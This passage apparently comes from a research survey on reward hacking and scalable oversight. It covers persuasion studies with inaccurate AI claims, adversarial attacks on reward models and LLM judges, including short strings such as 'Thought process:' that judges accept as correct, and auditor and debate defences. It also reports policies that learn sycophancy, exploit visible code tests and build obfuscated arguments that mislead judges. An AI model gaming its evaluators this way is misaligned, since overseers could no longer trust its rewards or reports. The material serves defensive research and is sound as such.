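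Asking models to argue with facts and evidence had a larger effect. It was the most persuasive of eight strategies, with 27% more impact than simply asking them to be persuasive. But with this instruction, 62% of claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The model also made over 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, which implies at least 9 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about 2.

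The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues prompted a Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims also had no extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. It is more likely that a large amount of specific information persuades people, and that models become less accurate when they produce more of it. A reward for being convincing could therefore increase the number of false claims even if people have no preference for them.

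The models in this study were instructed to persuade, unlike the policies that Wen and colleagues trained. The participants were also giving opinions on politics, so they had no correct answer to check. The results show how accuracy can suffer when people's reactions are the target, but they don't measure how well a careful evaluator would do.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with crowd-workers, professional fundraisers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI models were more persuasive than every group, even after some of the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place.

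Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied or invented things had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were false. Feeling that they had learned a lot was also associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. With so few groups, the difference between these figures is uncertain, and the researchers didn't vary accuracy at random. Participants also had no reward for catching errors, whereas Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators more for correct verdicts.

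The speed and length of the AI models' replies probably contributed to the problem. The models wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The models also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Spending one minute on each claim would take more than twice as long as the typical 14-minute conversation.

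Hackenburg and colleagues also tested AI models that had to write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. The number of claims fell to about 12 per conversation, and the AI was then no more persuasive than the debaters who had practised against it. Shorter answers might also help evaluators who have to check what they read, although this experiment measured changes in opinion, not whether people found errors.

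The timing of a rating matters too. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. Developers usually ask for ratings straight after a conversation, which in this study was when the effect was strongest.

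## Training judges on adversarial examples

Adversarial training repeatedly retrains a judge on bad outputs that it overrates. An attacker, usually another language model, searches for these outputs. A person, a rule or another model labels them as bad, and the developer retrains the judge on the labelled examples. The attacker then searches the new judge for remaining flaws. The aim is to remove the judge's worst mistakes before a policy can exploit them.

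Bukharin and colleagues trace the idea to Amodei and colleagues, who suggested in 2016 searching for outputs on which a reward model and human annotators disagree. Amodei and colleagues never built such a system, and Bukharin and colleagues think that relying on annotators this way would be expensive and difficult. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained a verifier adversarially in what they called prover-verifier games, where one model writes solutions and another checks them. Their method needs tasks with an answer key, such as GSM8K. If the verifier accepts a solution that is wrong according to the key, the solution can become a training example without anyone reading it. Stories and medical advice have no answer key, so labelling them is much harder.

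### Training an attacker

Bukharin and colleagues developed a version called Adv-RM for tasks without an answer key. The developer wants to improve one reward model, the target, and a second reward model takes the place of the key. The two can be very similar. In the simulated experiments, they differed only in the random seed that set the order of their training data. The researchers rescaled both models' scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

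The attacker starts as an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model and learns through reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *R*₁ is the target's score, *R*₂ the second model's score, and *T*(*x*) the target's average score for ordinary answers to the prompt. The constant *C* is large enough that an answer below this threshold always earns less than one above it. The attacker therefore has to write something that the target considers better than average, and within that limit it earns more the worse the second model rates the text.

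The multiplier λ was between 8 and 12 in the experiments. It needs to be large to steer the attacker toward answers that only the target rates above average. Suppose the target gives one answer 3 points and the second model gives it 1, so both rate it above average. Another answer gets 1 point from the target and −1 from the second model. With λ equal to 1, the attacker would earn 2 for either answer, because the two models' scores differ by 2 points in both cases. With λ equal to 10, it would earn −7 for the first answer and 11 for the second.

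A filter then discards weak attacks, keeping an answer only if the target scores it above the threshold and its value of *R*₁ − λ*R*₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. Each remaining answer becomes the rejected half of a preference pair. The preferred half is an ordinary answer to the same prompt that the target rates above average but below the attacker's answer. The target therefore ranks every new pair incorrectly. These pairs are especially influential in training because the Bradley-Terry loss is highest for wrong orderings.

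The researchers added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. They stopped after two rounds because the attacks no longer worked.

Disagreement between the two models is a usable label only in extreme cases. Bukharin and colleagues found that its correlation with quality, as scored by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, was −0.70 among the attacker's answers but only −0.05 among ordinary ones. A developer who penalised every disagreement during training would therefore mostly be adding noise.

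### What the attacks found

Under the simulation's stricter test, an attack succeeded if the target scored the answer above average and the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The attacker succeeded on every test prompt. A policy simply trained against the target for three times the best number of steps succeeded on 1.3%, and its answers often had only minor quirks, such as too much formatting. When the researchers weighted the two reward models equally, the attacker's success rate on training prompts fell from 93% to 16%.

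They also attacked three leading reward models. The table shows how often each evaluator preferred the ordinary answer in pairs where the target preferred the attacker's.

| Target reward model | Example of what it overrated | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
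| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Text without punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The human figures come from four annotators and only 50 pairs per method, but the annotators didn't know which method had produced an answer. Attacks on the Skywork model carried over weakly to other reward models, and attacks on either Nemotron model didn't work on the other. Each model seems to have its own crude weaknesses, which a developer would struggle to guess in advance.

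On real preference data, a policy trained with a reward model retrained using Adv-RM stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as one trained with an ordinary reward model. In the simulation, the best quality a policy reached rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality declined later and less. The retrained reward model scored only slightly higher on a standard test (84.0 compared with 83.3). The procedure took about three times as much computing as ordinary training (672 GPU-hours compared with 224). Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the resulting policies worse, and Bukharin and colleagues suspect this is because the attacks resemble one another.

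The attacks stopped succeeding after two rounds, but the reward model may still have had flaws that this attacker couldn't find and that a policy might find in a long training run. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, ran into this problem with a reward model for clinical counselling trained on psychologists' preferences. They collected the undesirable habits that a policy had learned from it, built about 15,000 new preference pairs to discourage those habits, and added them to the roughly 30,000 original examples. A policy trained against the new reward model hacked it too, mostly through different habits. The reward model's accuracy on its own test set was practically the same before and after retraining (78.5% and 78.6%), so this test didn't reveal either set of flaws.

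That was a single round of retraining, and the examples came from an ordinary policy instead of a dedicated attacker. More rounds might have helped, but each requires a new reward model and a new training run, and nobody knows beforehand how many will be enough.

### Who decides that an output is bad

Adversarial training can improve a judge only on flaws that its labeller can identify. In Adv-RM, the labeller is a second reward model, which can be wrong.

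The second model may give a low score to an unusual but excellent reply. If the target scores that reply highly, the attacker gets a high reward and the reply enters the training data as an example of bad writing. For the two Nemotron models, human annotators didn't prefer the ordinary answer in 17% and 21% of pairs. Some of these were probably ties, but if such pairs went into training, up to about a fifth of the new labels would be wrong or doubtful.

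Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss bad answers that all the reward models overrate. This limitation seems likely to matter most for persuasive errors, though they did not test this. Gibberish that scores well with one reward model often scores poorly with another, whereas a fluent argument with an invented statistic could score well with any model trained on similar human ratings. The attacker would even learn to avoid such arguments, because with λ equal to 10, an answer that scores 2 with both models gives it a reward of −18.

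Suppose a judge overrates 100 wrong answers, 50 crude and 50 persuasive, and a second model also accepts 5 of the crude ones and 45 of the persuasive ones. If only the answers the two models disagree about enter the training data, it will contain 45 crude answers and 5 persuasive ones. Even if retraining fixed all 50 of these errors, the judge would still accept the other 50 wrong answers, 45 of them persuasive. It would nevertheless appear very robust in tests with crude attacks.

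A labeller that is more capable than the judge, or less like it, should help, but it won't necessarily be independent. Zhou's self-play experiment produced wrong answers that fooled judges from several model families. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, policies trained against small reasoning judges also earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b, the stronger model that served as the gold standard. In the table, Llama 405B preferred the ordinary answer in only 24% of the pairs built to fool the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, while people preferred it in 83%. Llama's figure is somewhat lower because it had to choose the same answer in both orders, but Bukharin and colleagues also note that adversarial examples may fool LLM judges.

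When a task has an answer key, developers can use it to label the judge's training examples, and the quality of the writing won't affect the labels. But the key usually covers only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning is still labeled as correct. A developer who trained a judge this way on mathematics and then used it to evaluate medical advice would also be assuming that it had learned to detect errors in general, and not just to recognize how wrong math solutions tend to look.

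People can label any output and easily spot missing punctuation or a repeated prompt, but they are much worse at spotting convincing wrong arguments, which matter most here. In Wen and colleagues' study, hurried evaluators accepted 65% of a trained policy's wrong arguments. If similar evaluators labelled an attacker's output, they might mark about two thirds of its most convincing wrong arguments as good, and retraining on those labels would make the judge more likely to accept such arguments. Experts with more time would make fewer mistakes, but each label would cost more. A critic could also help labellers by pointing out errors. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses this kind of help during training itself, while keeping the judge frozen.

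### Examples that need no labeller

Developers can sometimes construct examples that are certain to be bad. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* after one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters, kept accepting them even though it had reference answers to compare them with.

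Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten strings that contain no answer, including a single blank space and a colon. On a set of questions from many subjects, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67% of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted it only 12% of the time, so larger judges weren't necessarily more robust. GPT-4o accepted the phrase 29% of the time and Claude 4 accepted it 0.5% of the time. Asking judges to reason first or taking a majority vote didn't reliably help. Removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the answer and the reference, helped substantially.

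To build a better judge, the researchers started with 160,000 existing examples, each with a question, a reference, an answer and a verdict. They sampled 20,000 of these, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each question, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. In a typical one, GPT-4o-mini writes that solving the problem requires finding two sets and their intersection. Such a sentence can't be a complete solution, so the researchers labelled all 20,000 as wrong without checking them. They then fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on the combined data.

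The retrained judges almost never accepted the ten strings, none of which had appeared among the new examples. An earlier judge serves as a control because it had the same 7-billion-parameter base model and the original 160,000 examples, but not the extra 20,000. On a set of general reasoning questions, it accepted "Thought process:" 10.9% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the new judge. The protection also extended to punctuation marks, although the training sentences were all in ordinary language. However, the larger retrained judge still accepted a lone comma about 5% of the time on those questions.

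The additional negative examples didn't make the judge too strict. The smaller retrained judge's agreement with human graders on 500 answers was 0.90, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) also hardened a judge against short strings, and the judge wrongly accepted about 94% fewer answers when a policy was trained against it on math problems.

This approach works because a first sentence on its own is not a solution, whatever it says, so nobody has to judge its quality. But the same method can't produce a complete, fluent and wrong answer, since truncation removes the parts that could make it convincing. For complete answers, Zhao and colleagues still relied on judgments from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had accepted "Solution" in the collapsed run. Any systematic mistakes it made on ordinary answers would have gone into the new judge's training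 data.

### When one attack protects against another

If a judge learned a general resistance to manipulation, training on one kind of attack would protect it against others. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested this in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, using reward models and two kinds of search model, retrievers and rerankers, which score a passage's relevance to a query.

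The attacks on the reward models used 100 prompts, each with one good answer and three bad ones, all of which the models initially ranked correctly. Three of the attacks edited a bad answer until it scored higher than the good one. The simplest swapped, deleted or duplicated letters and words. Another, HotFlip, used the reward model's gradients to choose replacement tokens, and a third had a language model suggest replacements that fit the context. Each attack could make up to 512 edits, with 256 candidates at each step. The fourth attack inserted an unrelated sentence into the good answer and succeeded if the score went up.

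The table gives the share of successful attacks on a 3-billion-parameter reward model after different kinds of training.

| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip | Contextual replacements | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Against simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Against HotFlip | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Against inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
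| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

The defences were partly specific to the attack. Training against inserted sentences nearly eliminated the vulnerability to them but lowered HotFlip's success rate by only about 3 points. Combined training, which also added small disturbances to the model's internal representation of each word, gave the best or joint-best protection in three of the four columns. No defence did much against contextual replacements, although the average number of edits needed rose from 49 to 83.

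Training against one attack protected reward models against other attacks better than it protected search models. Among the search models, a reranker trained against inserted sentences became slightly easier to fool with HotFlip, and one trained against simple edits became slightly more vulnerable to inserted sentences. The high success rates in the table come from an attacker with 512 edits and thousands of attempts, which tests a model far harder than any ordinary input would. Tamber and colleagues chose this large budget because smaller ones made every model look safer than it was.

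They also trained policies based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against the reward models, and used Gemini 3 Flash to compare the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts. With the weaker of two KL penalties, Gemini chose the policy trained with a combined-training reward model 46.3% of the time and the policy trained with an ordinary one 42.6% of the time. The rest were ties. The difference is statistically significant but small. The policies trained with the hardened reward models also drifted less from the starting model.

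The reward model with the strongest adversarial training had a higher loss on ordinary preference pairs than the model with no adversarial training, but it produced better policies. A developer choosing reward models by their loss on held-out pairs would have rejected it. This result fits the earlier evidence that accurate judges can make poor rewards.

All these attacks alter or insert text without regard to its meaning. None of them uses well-argued falsehoods, so the experiments can't show whether learning to resist these attacks also helps a judge detect false claims. Some defences helped little even against other ways of editing a sentence, which is a reason to doubt that they would help with false claims.

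### A hacker and an auditor

A developer can train a separate detector instead of retraining the reward model. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train two models while keeping the reward model frozen. A language model called the Hacker learns to write answers that get high scores and escape detection. A small classifier called the Auditor learns to estimate the probability that an answer deserves its score. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activity just before it produces a score, rather than the answer's text.

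The Auditor's good examples are answers that people preferred in the original data, checked with a measure of quality specific to each task. Its bad examples come from the Hacker. Some of the Hacker's answers may be good, so the researchers choose among them with a suspicion score:

$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

*G* measures how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer scores 2, the rejected one 1 and the Hacker's 4, then *G* is (4 − 2)/1, or 2. *C* compares the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's answer with the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one, within the reward model's internal representation. It equals 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The most suspicious answers are those that far outscore the preferred answer without resembling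 it. With *G* equal to 2, an answer with a *C* of 0.9 has a suspicion score of 0.2, and one with a *C* of 0.1 has a score of 1.8.

After this contest, the researchers freeze the Auditor and use it to train an ordinary policy with the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where *A* is the Auditor's estimate and γ determines how severely suspicion counts. With γ equal to 2, an answer that the Auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine keeps 81% of its reward, while one at 20% keeps only 4%. The formula needs positive scores to work as intended, since multiplying a score of −2 by 0.04 would raise it almost to zero. A Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero, so a developer would have to rescale the scores first.

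Beigi and colleagues compared this defence with others on three problems. The table shows results on two of those problems for Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy is how often the policy gives up a correct answer when a user disagrees, and gaming is the share of programs that exploit visible tests instead of solving the task.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Gaming | Programs correct on hidden tests |
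|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

With the Auditor, sycophancy was almost as low as before reinforcement learning, and the policy kept nearly all of its gain in helpfulness. Gaming was still about five times as common as at the start. The Auditor also did best on the third problem, overlong answers, cutting the average length from 341 tokens to 157. Results for two other base models were similar.

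The comparison with the retrained reward model is especially informative because both defences used the Hacker's answers. Beigi and colleagues say the Auditor did better because it checks every answer throughout training, while retraining is a one-time repair that a policy can eventually get around. But the Auditor doesn't change during that stage either. It may instead make better use of the evidence, because the reward model's internal activity contains more information than its final score. Among 1,000 high-scoring answers, half of them exploits, the average reward was 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits, while the Auditor's average estimates were 0.89 and 0.21. This test probably overstates the Auditor's performance, because the genuine answers came from the same pool as its good training examples.

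The researchers think Adv-RM did worse because its two reward models share the biases of their training data. They didn't test this separately, but one would expect Adv-RM to do worse if errors that fool both models never enter the training set.

The Auditor has a related weakness because its suspicion score uses human preferences as its standard. An answer that improves in the direction people liked looks genuine even if they liked it for a bad reason. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't address such failures or flaws in the preference data itself. If raters had often preferred confident falsehoods, a confident falsehood would have a high *C* and a low suspicion score. The extra check on the good examples can catch some of these errors, but only on tasks with a reliable measure of quality.

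Auditors also protected best against the kinds of hacking they had trained on. Those trained on either sycophancy or overlong answers detected the other fairly well, scoring 0.75 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Detection transferred less well between these problems and gaming in code, with scores of 0.55 to 0.62. Hacking spread more readily than the ability to detect it. When a Hacker was trained only to game programming tests, its rate of sycophancy also rose, from 36.2% to 58.7%.

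### Changing the reward while the policy trains

Apart from any further rounds of retraining, all of these methods prepare a defence before the final policy starts training. The policy can then shift to outputs that the attacker never produced, so some researchers update the reward as new behaviours appear.

Baldo and colleagues do this with penalties. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs along with their scores and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one penalty at a time to a list, and a smaller model checks every new output against the list. The reward is

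$$r = R - 0.5\,n$$

where *R* is the reward model's score and *n* the number of penalties that apply. A penalty leaves the list once sampled outputs no longer trigger it. The reward model stays as it was, so the developer doesn't have to restart training.

In the counselling task, the policy trained without penalties began about 60% of its replies with "Okay", up from almost none. In creative writing, almost all of its stories eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Neither habit is harmful in a single answer, so a labeller who saw one pair at a time would have had little reason to object. The problem is visible only across many outputs, so it helps to read them in batches.

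Both policies trained for 200 steps, and the researchers used outside benchmarks to estimate quality. The counselling score fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 without penalties, and from 3.92 to 3.80 with them. The creative writing score fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8 without penalties, and from 62.1 to 60.5 with them. The penalties raised the peak of both scores and reduced the later decline.

GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, so the policy could have been learning that model's preferences. Grading with another model, Kimi K3, gave a similar final advantage (4.06 compared with 3.54), which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. The method can only penalise habits that a language model recognises as undesirable, and only after they appear in several outputs, so it can't prevent the policy from learning them in the first place.

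Another option is to update the rubric. In *HarnessRL*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical, scientific, writing, role-play and instruction-following tasks, using a fixed 31-billion-parameter Gemma model as the judge. A system built on the same model looked for criteria that rewarded superficial features and rewrote them. It also changed which prompts the policy trained on and gave the policy temporary hints for criteria it couldn't yet meet.

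Before adopting a rewritten criterion, the system uses it to regrade the policy's latest answers. It accepts the change only if their average score falls by between 3.1 and 28 points out of 100. The lower limit excludes drops that could be random variation between two gradings of the same answers. Closing a loophole should lower scores by removing undeserved credit, but a rubric that had merely become harsher could also pass this test.

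At the end of training, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 rank the answers to each prompt without seeing the rubric. With updated rubrics, the reward put 48.9% of pairs in the same order as Claude did, compared with 38.4% with fixed rubrics. The share of pairs that the reward separated in a way that didn't match Claude's ranking fell from 34.0% to 27.2%, so by Claude's standard the policy still got a misleading or unsupported signal on more than a quarter of pairs. Both answers had the same reward in the remaining pairs. The 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 49.8 on five outside benchmarks with updated rubrics, compared with 43.9 with fixed ones. Four of these benchmarks don't use the training judge, so the improvement can't come only from exploiting that judge's scoring.

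Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that updating the judge and policy together isn't enough if they settle into a less visible form of reward hacking. They cite evidence that a system that generates all its own rewards often fails to develop a reliable judge, and conclude that human preference data from outside the loop is still necessary. *HarnessRL* used no such data in its updates, but its researchers checked some of the labels afterwards. Three annotators reviewed 50 cases in which the system had flagged a criterion for rewarding something superficial, and the majority agreed in 86% of them. In the other seven cases, the annotators thought the criterion was sound.

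## Debate between a writer and a critic

Debate gives the judge more to read instead of retraining it or rewriting its rubric. A writer answers a prompt, and a critic argues that the answer is wrong. The judge reads both and decides who wins, and training rewards the winner. The same policy can play both roles, so the critic can improve along with the writer, whereas a retrained judge stays the same until someone retrains it again.

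The critic can also make the judge's task easier. A judge that overlooked the false sum 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 might catch the error if a critic wrote that the total is 41, because the judge would then have only one line to check. After training, the developer can drop the critic and use the writer's answers alone.

### The proposal and its theorem

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a game for questions too hard for people to judge unaided. In their version, two players each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which player gave the most true and useful information, and one player's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested for each kind of task.

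"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two players debating where a user should go on vacation. One answers Alaska and the other Bali, which is warmer. The Alaska player replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali player replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination or know about passports beforehand. Each player raises whatever most damages the other's answer, so a short debate can follow the one line of argument that decides the question.

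Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about counting primes. Suppose the writer claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. Asked for the count in each half, the writer says four up to 8, which is right, and three from 9 to 16, which is wrong. The critic picks the second half. The writer now claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and the critic picks the last four numbers. Two splits later, the writer is left claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge only has to check that claim. Doubling the range adds one split, so a debate about the primes up to a million would need about 20.

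In general, a debate in which the players alternate has the form

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)$$

where *q* is the question, each *x* is a statement and *H* is the judge, a procedure that runs in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length). The formula means that the first player has an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, the first player has an answer to it, and so on until the judge says yes. With one statement and no opponent, a judge of this kind can handle the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once somebody has written them down. With polynomially many statements, it can handle everything in PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number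 of turns is one of these.

The theorem assumes that both players play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge gets the last step right. In the example with primes, the critic must know the true count in every range. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real models to solve all of PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research should start from what models can learn, and warns against reading the theorem to mean that people could supervise any model that solves problems in PSPACE.

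### Errors that neither player can find

Real players have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit that. For example, if 8,633 were prime, dividing 2 to the power of 8,632 by it would leave a remainder of 1. It doesn't, so 8,633 is not prime, although this test doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest writer could still claim that it is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 50 and none from 51 to 92. Together, those two claims would be enough to prove it, but the second is false because 8,633 is 89 × 97.

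The critic can find the factors of a number this small and point to the false claim. If the number has several hundred digits, the test still works, but finding the factors can be practically impossible. Both players then know that one of the writer's claims is false, but not which one. The critic can only guess, the writer splits the range the critic chose again, and the judge almost certainly ends up checking a range that contains no factor.

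Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, named this the obfuscated-arguments problem. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges and found that a dishonest debater could apparently build such an argument for every question they studied. The debater repeatedly picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. Eventually, the debater has either a true claim to defend or a collection of plausible false premises from which almost anything follows.

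The judge can't believe a critic who says only that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a correct argument. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking 20 steps at random finds it only 2% of the time, so the flawed argument usually looks identical to a correct one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws or robust enough to hold despite a few. They think many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

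The players can avoid the problem by writing out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) gives protocols in which an honest player needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if a dishonest one uses exponentially many. But as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, this gives up the main attraction of the 2018 proposal, that the players would have to spell out only a small part of the argument.

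### Putting probabilities on the parts

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead let the critic express uncertainty. Their writer, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Their critic, the estimator, doesn't have to find the false one and only gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too low or too high. If the judge checks that subclaim next, the prover's reward is proportional to

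$$a\,(z-p)$$

where *p* is the estimator's probability, *z* is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false, and *a* is +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it accepted the estimate.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither player knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, which averages zero. Betting that 90% is too high also averages zero. The prover therefore gains nothing on average from a flawed argument, even though neither player can find the flaw.

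In the full protocol, the players keep splitting the chosen subclaim, and each round compares the estimator's new probabilities with the probability it gave previously. The stakes rise each round, so an honest prover who exposes a dishonest estimator only at the end still gains more than it loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover from profiting without using much more computing power than the prover. However, the computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per split, so that number has to stay small.

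An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it also knows the right answer to every subclaim and its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't change the conclusion much. If a conclusion needs five independent findings to all be true, and each has a 90% chance, the conclusion has a 59% chance of holding. Lowering each finding to 85% cuts this to 44%. If any three of the five are enough, the same change lowers the chance only from 99% to 97%. A long proof in which every step matters is unstable, so an estimator could defeat it by doubting each step slightly.

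Arguments with plenty of independent evidence can meet the stability condition, but the protocol doesn't check whether the evidence is independent. Five medical reviews that all rely on the same trial would look like five independent findings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that independence has to be established by other means, and that safety depends on it if a developer uses independent evidence to make arguments stable.

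*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the work, leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments. In the discussion below it, Barnes praised the mathematics but wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from the physics debates, because it rules out arguments in which errors accumulate. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscation is. He also said that the two players need similar knowledge, and that a systematic bias in the human judges could undermine the guarantee.

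### Experiments before 2026

Irving and colleagues tested debate without language. They trained a judge to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, which it did with 59.4% accuracy. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, each arguing for a digit it had named in advance, the judge sided with the honest player on 88.9% of the images. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent any, and that restriction is hard to impose on text.

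Later experiments mostly compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), studies by Michael et al. (2023), Khan et al. (2024) and Kenton, Siegel et al. (2024) found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. In many of these experiments, the judge answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage shrank when the judge could read the story too. Some of the benefit therefore came from debaters quoting the relevant passage, which doesn't help a judge that has all the information but can't tell whether the reasoning is sound.

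Most of these studies measured whether debate helped a judge, without training the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) is an exception. It found that training models to debate reading questions raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the experiment couldn't test whether training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

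### Training against a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy with a frozen judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition. They used the answer key only to measure the results. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

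In each debate, the policy wrote a solution, then took the critic's role and wrote a critique. Both players could reason privately before writing. The judge read the problem, the solution and the critique, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The writer's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic's was the remaining share, so if the writer won six of the eight votes, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

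Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution. Training on true labels, which serves as an approximate upper limit, reached 77.3%. The critic therefore recovered

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 45\%$$

of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge. The percentage is less certain than it looks because there was only one run with true labels. If that run had peaked one point higher, the share would be 37%, and one point lower would make it 57%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

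A gain of two points is small, and a developer without an answer key couldn't be sure of getting even that. The researchers found each peak by checking accuracy against the key. The developer would see only the reward, and in the runs without a critic, the reward kept rising after accuracy had started to fall. With the critic, accuracy took longer to peak but then stayed close to its peak, so choosing when to stop mattered much less.

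The judge also stayed reliable for much longer. Kenton and colleagues tracked this with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

$$\text{MCC}=(t-f)\,\sqrt{\frac{a\,(1-a)}{p\,(1-p)}}$$

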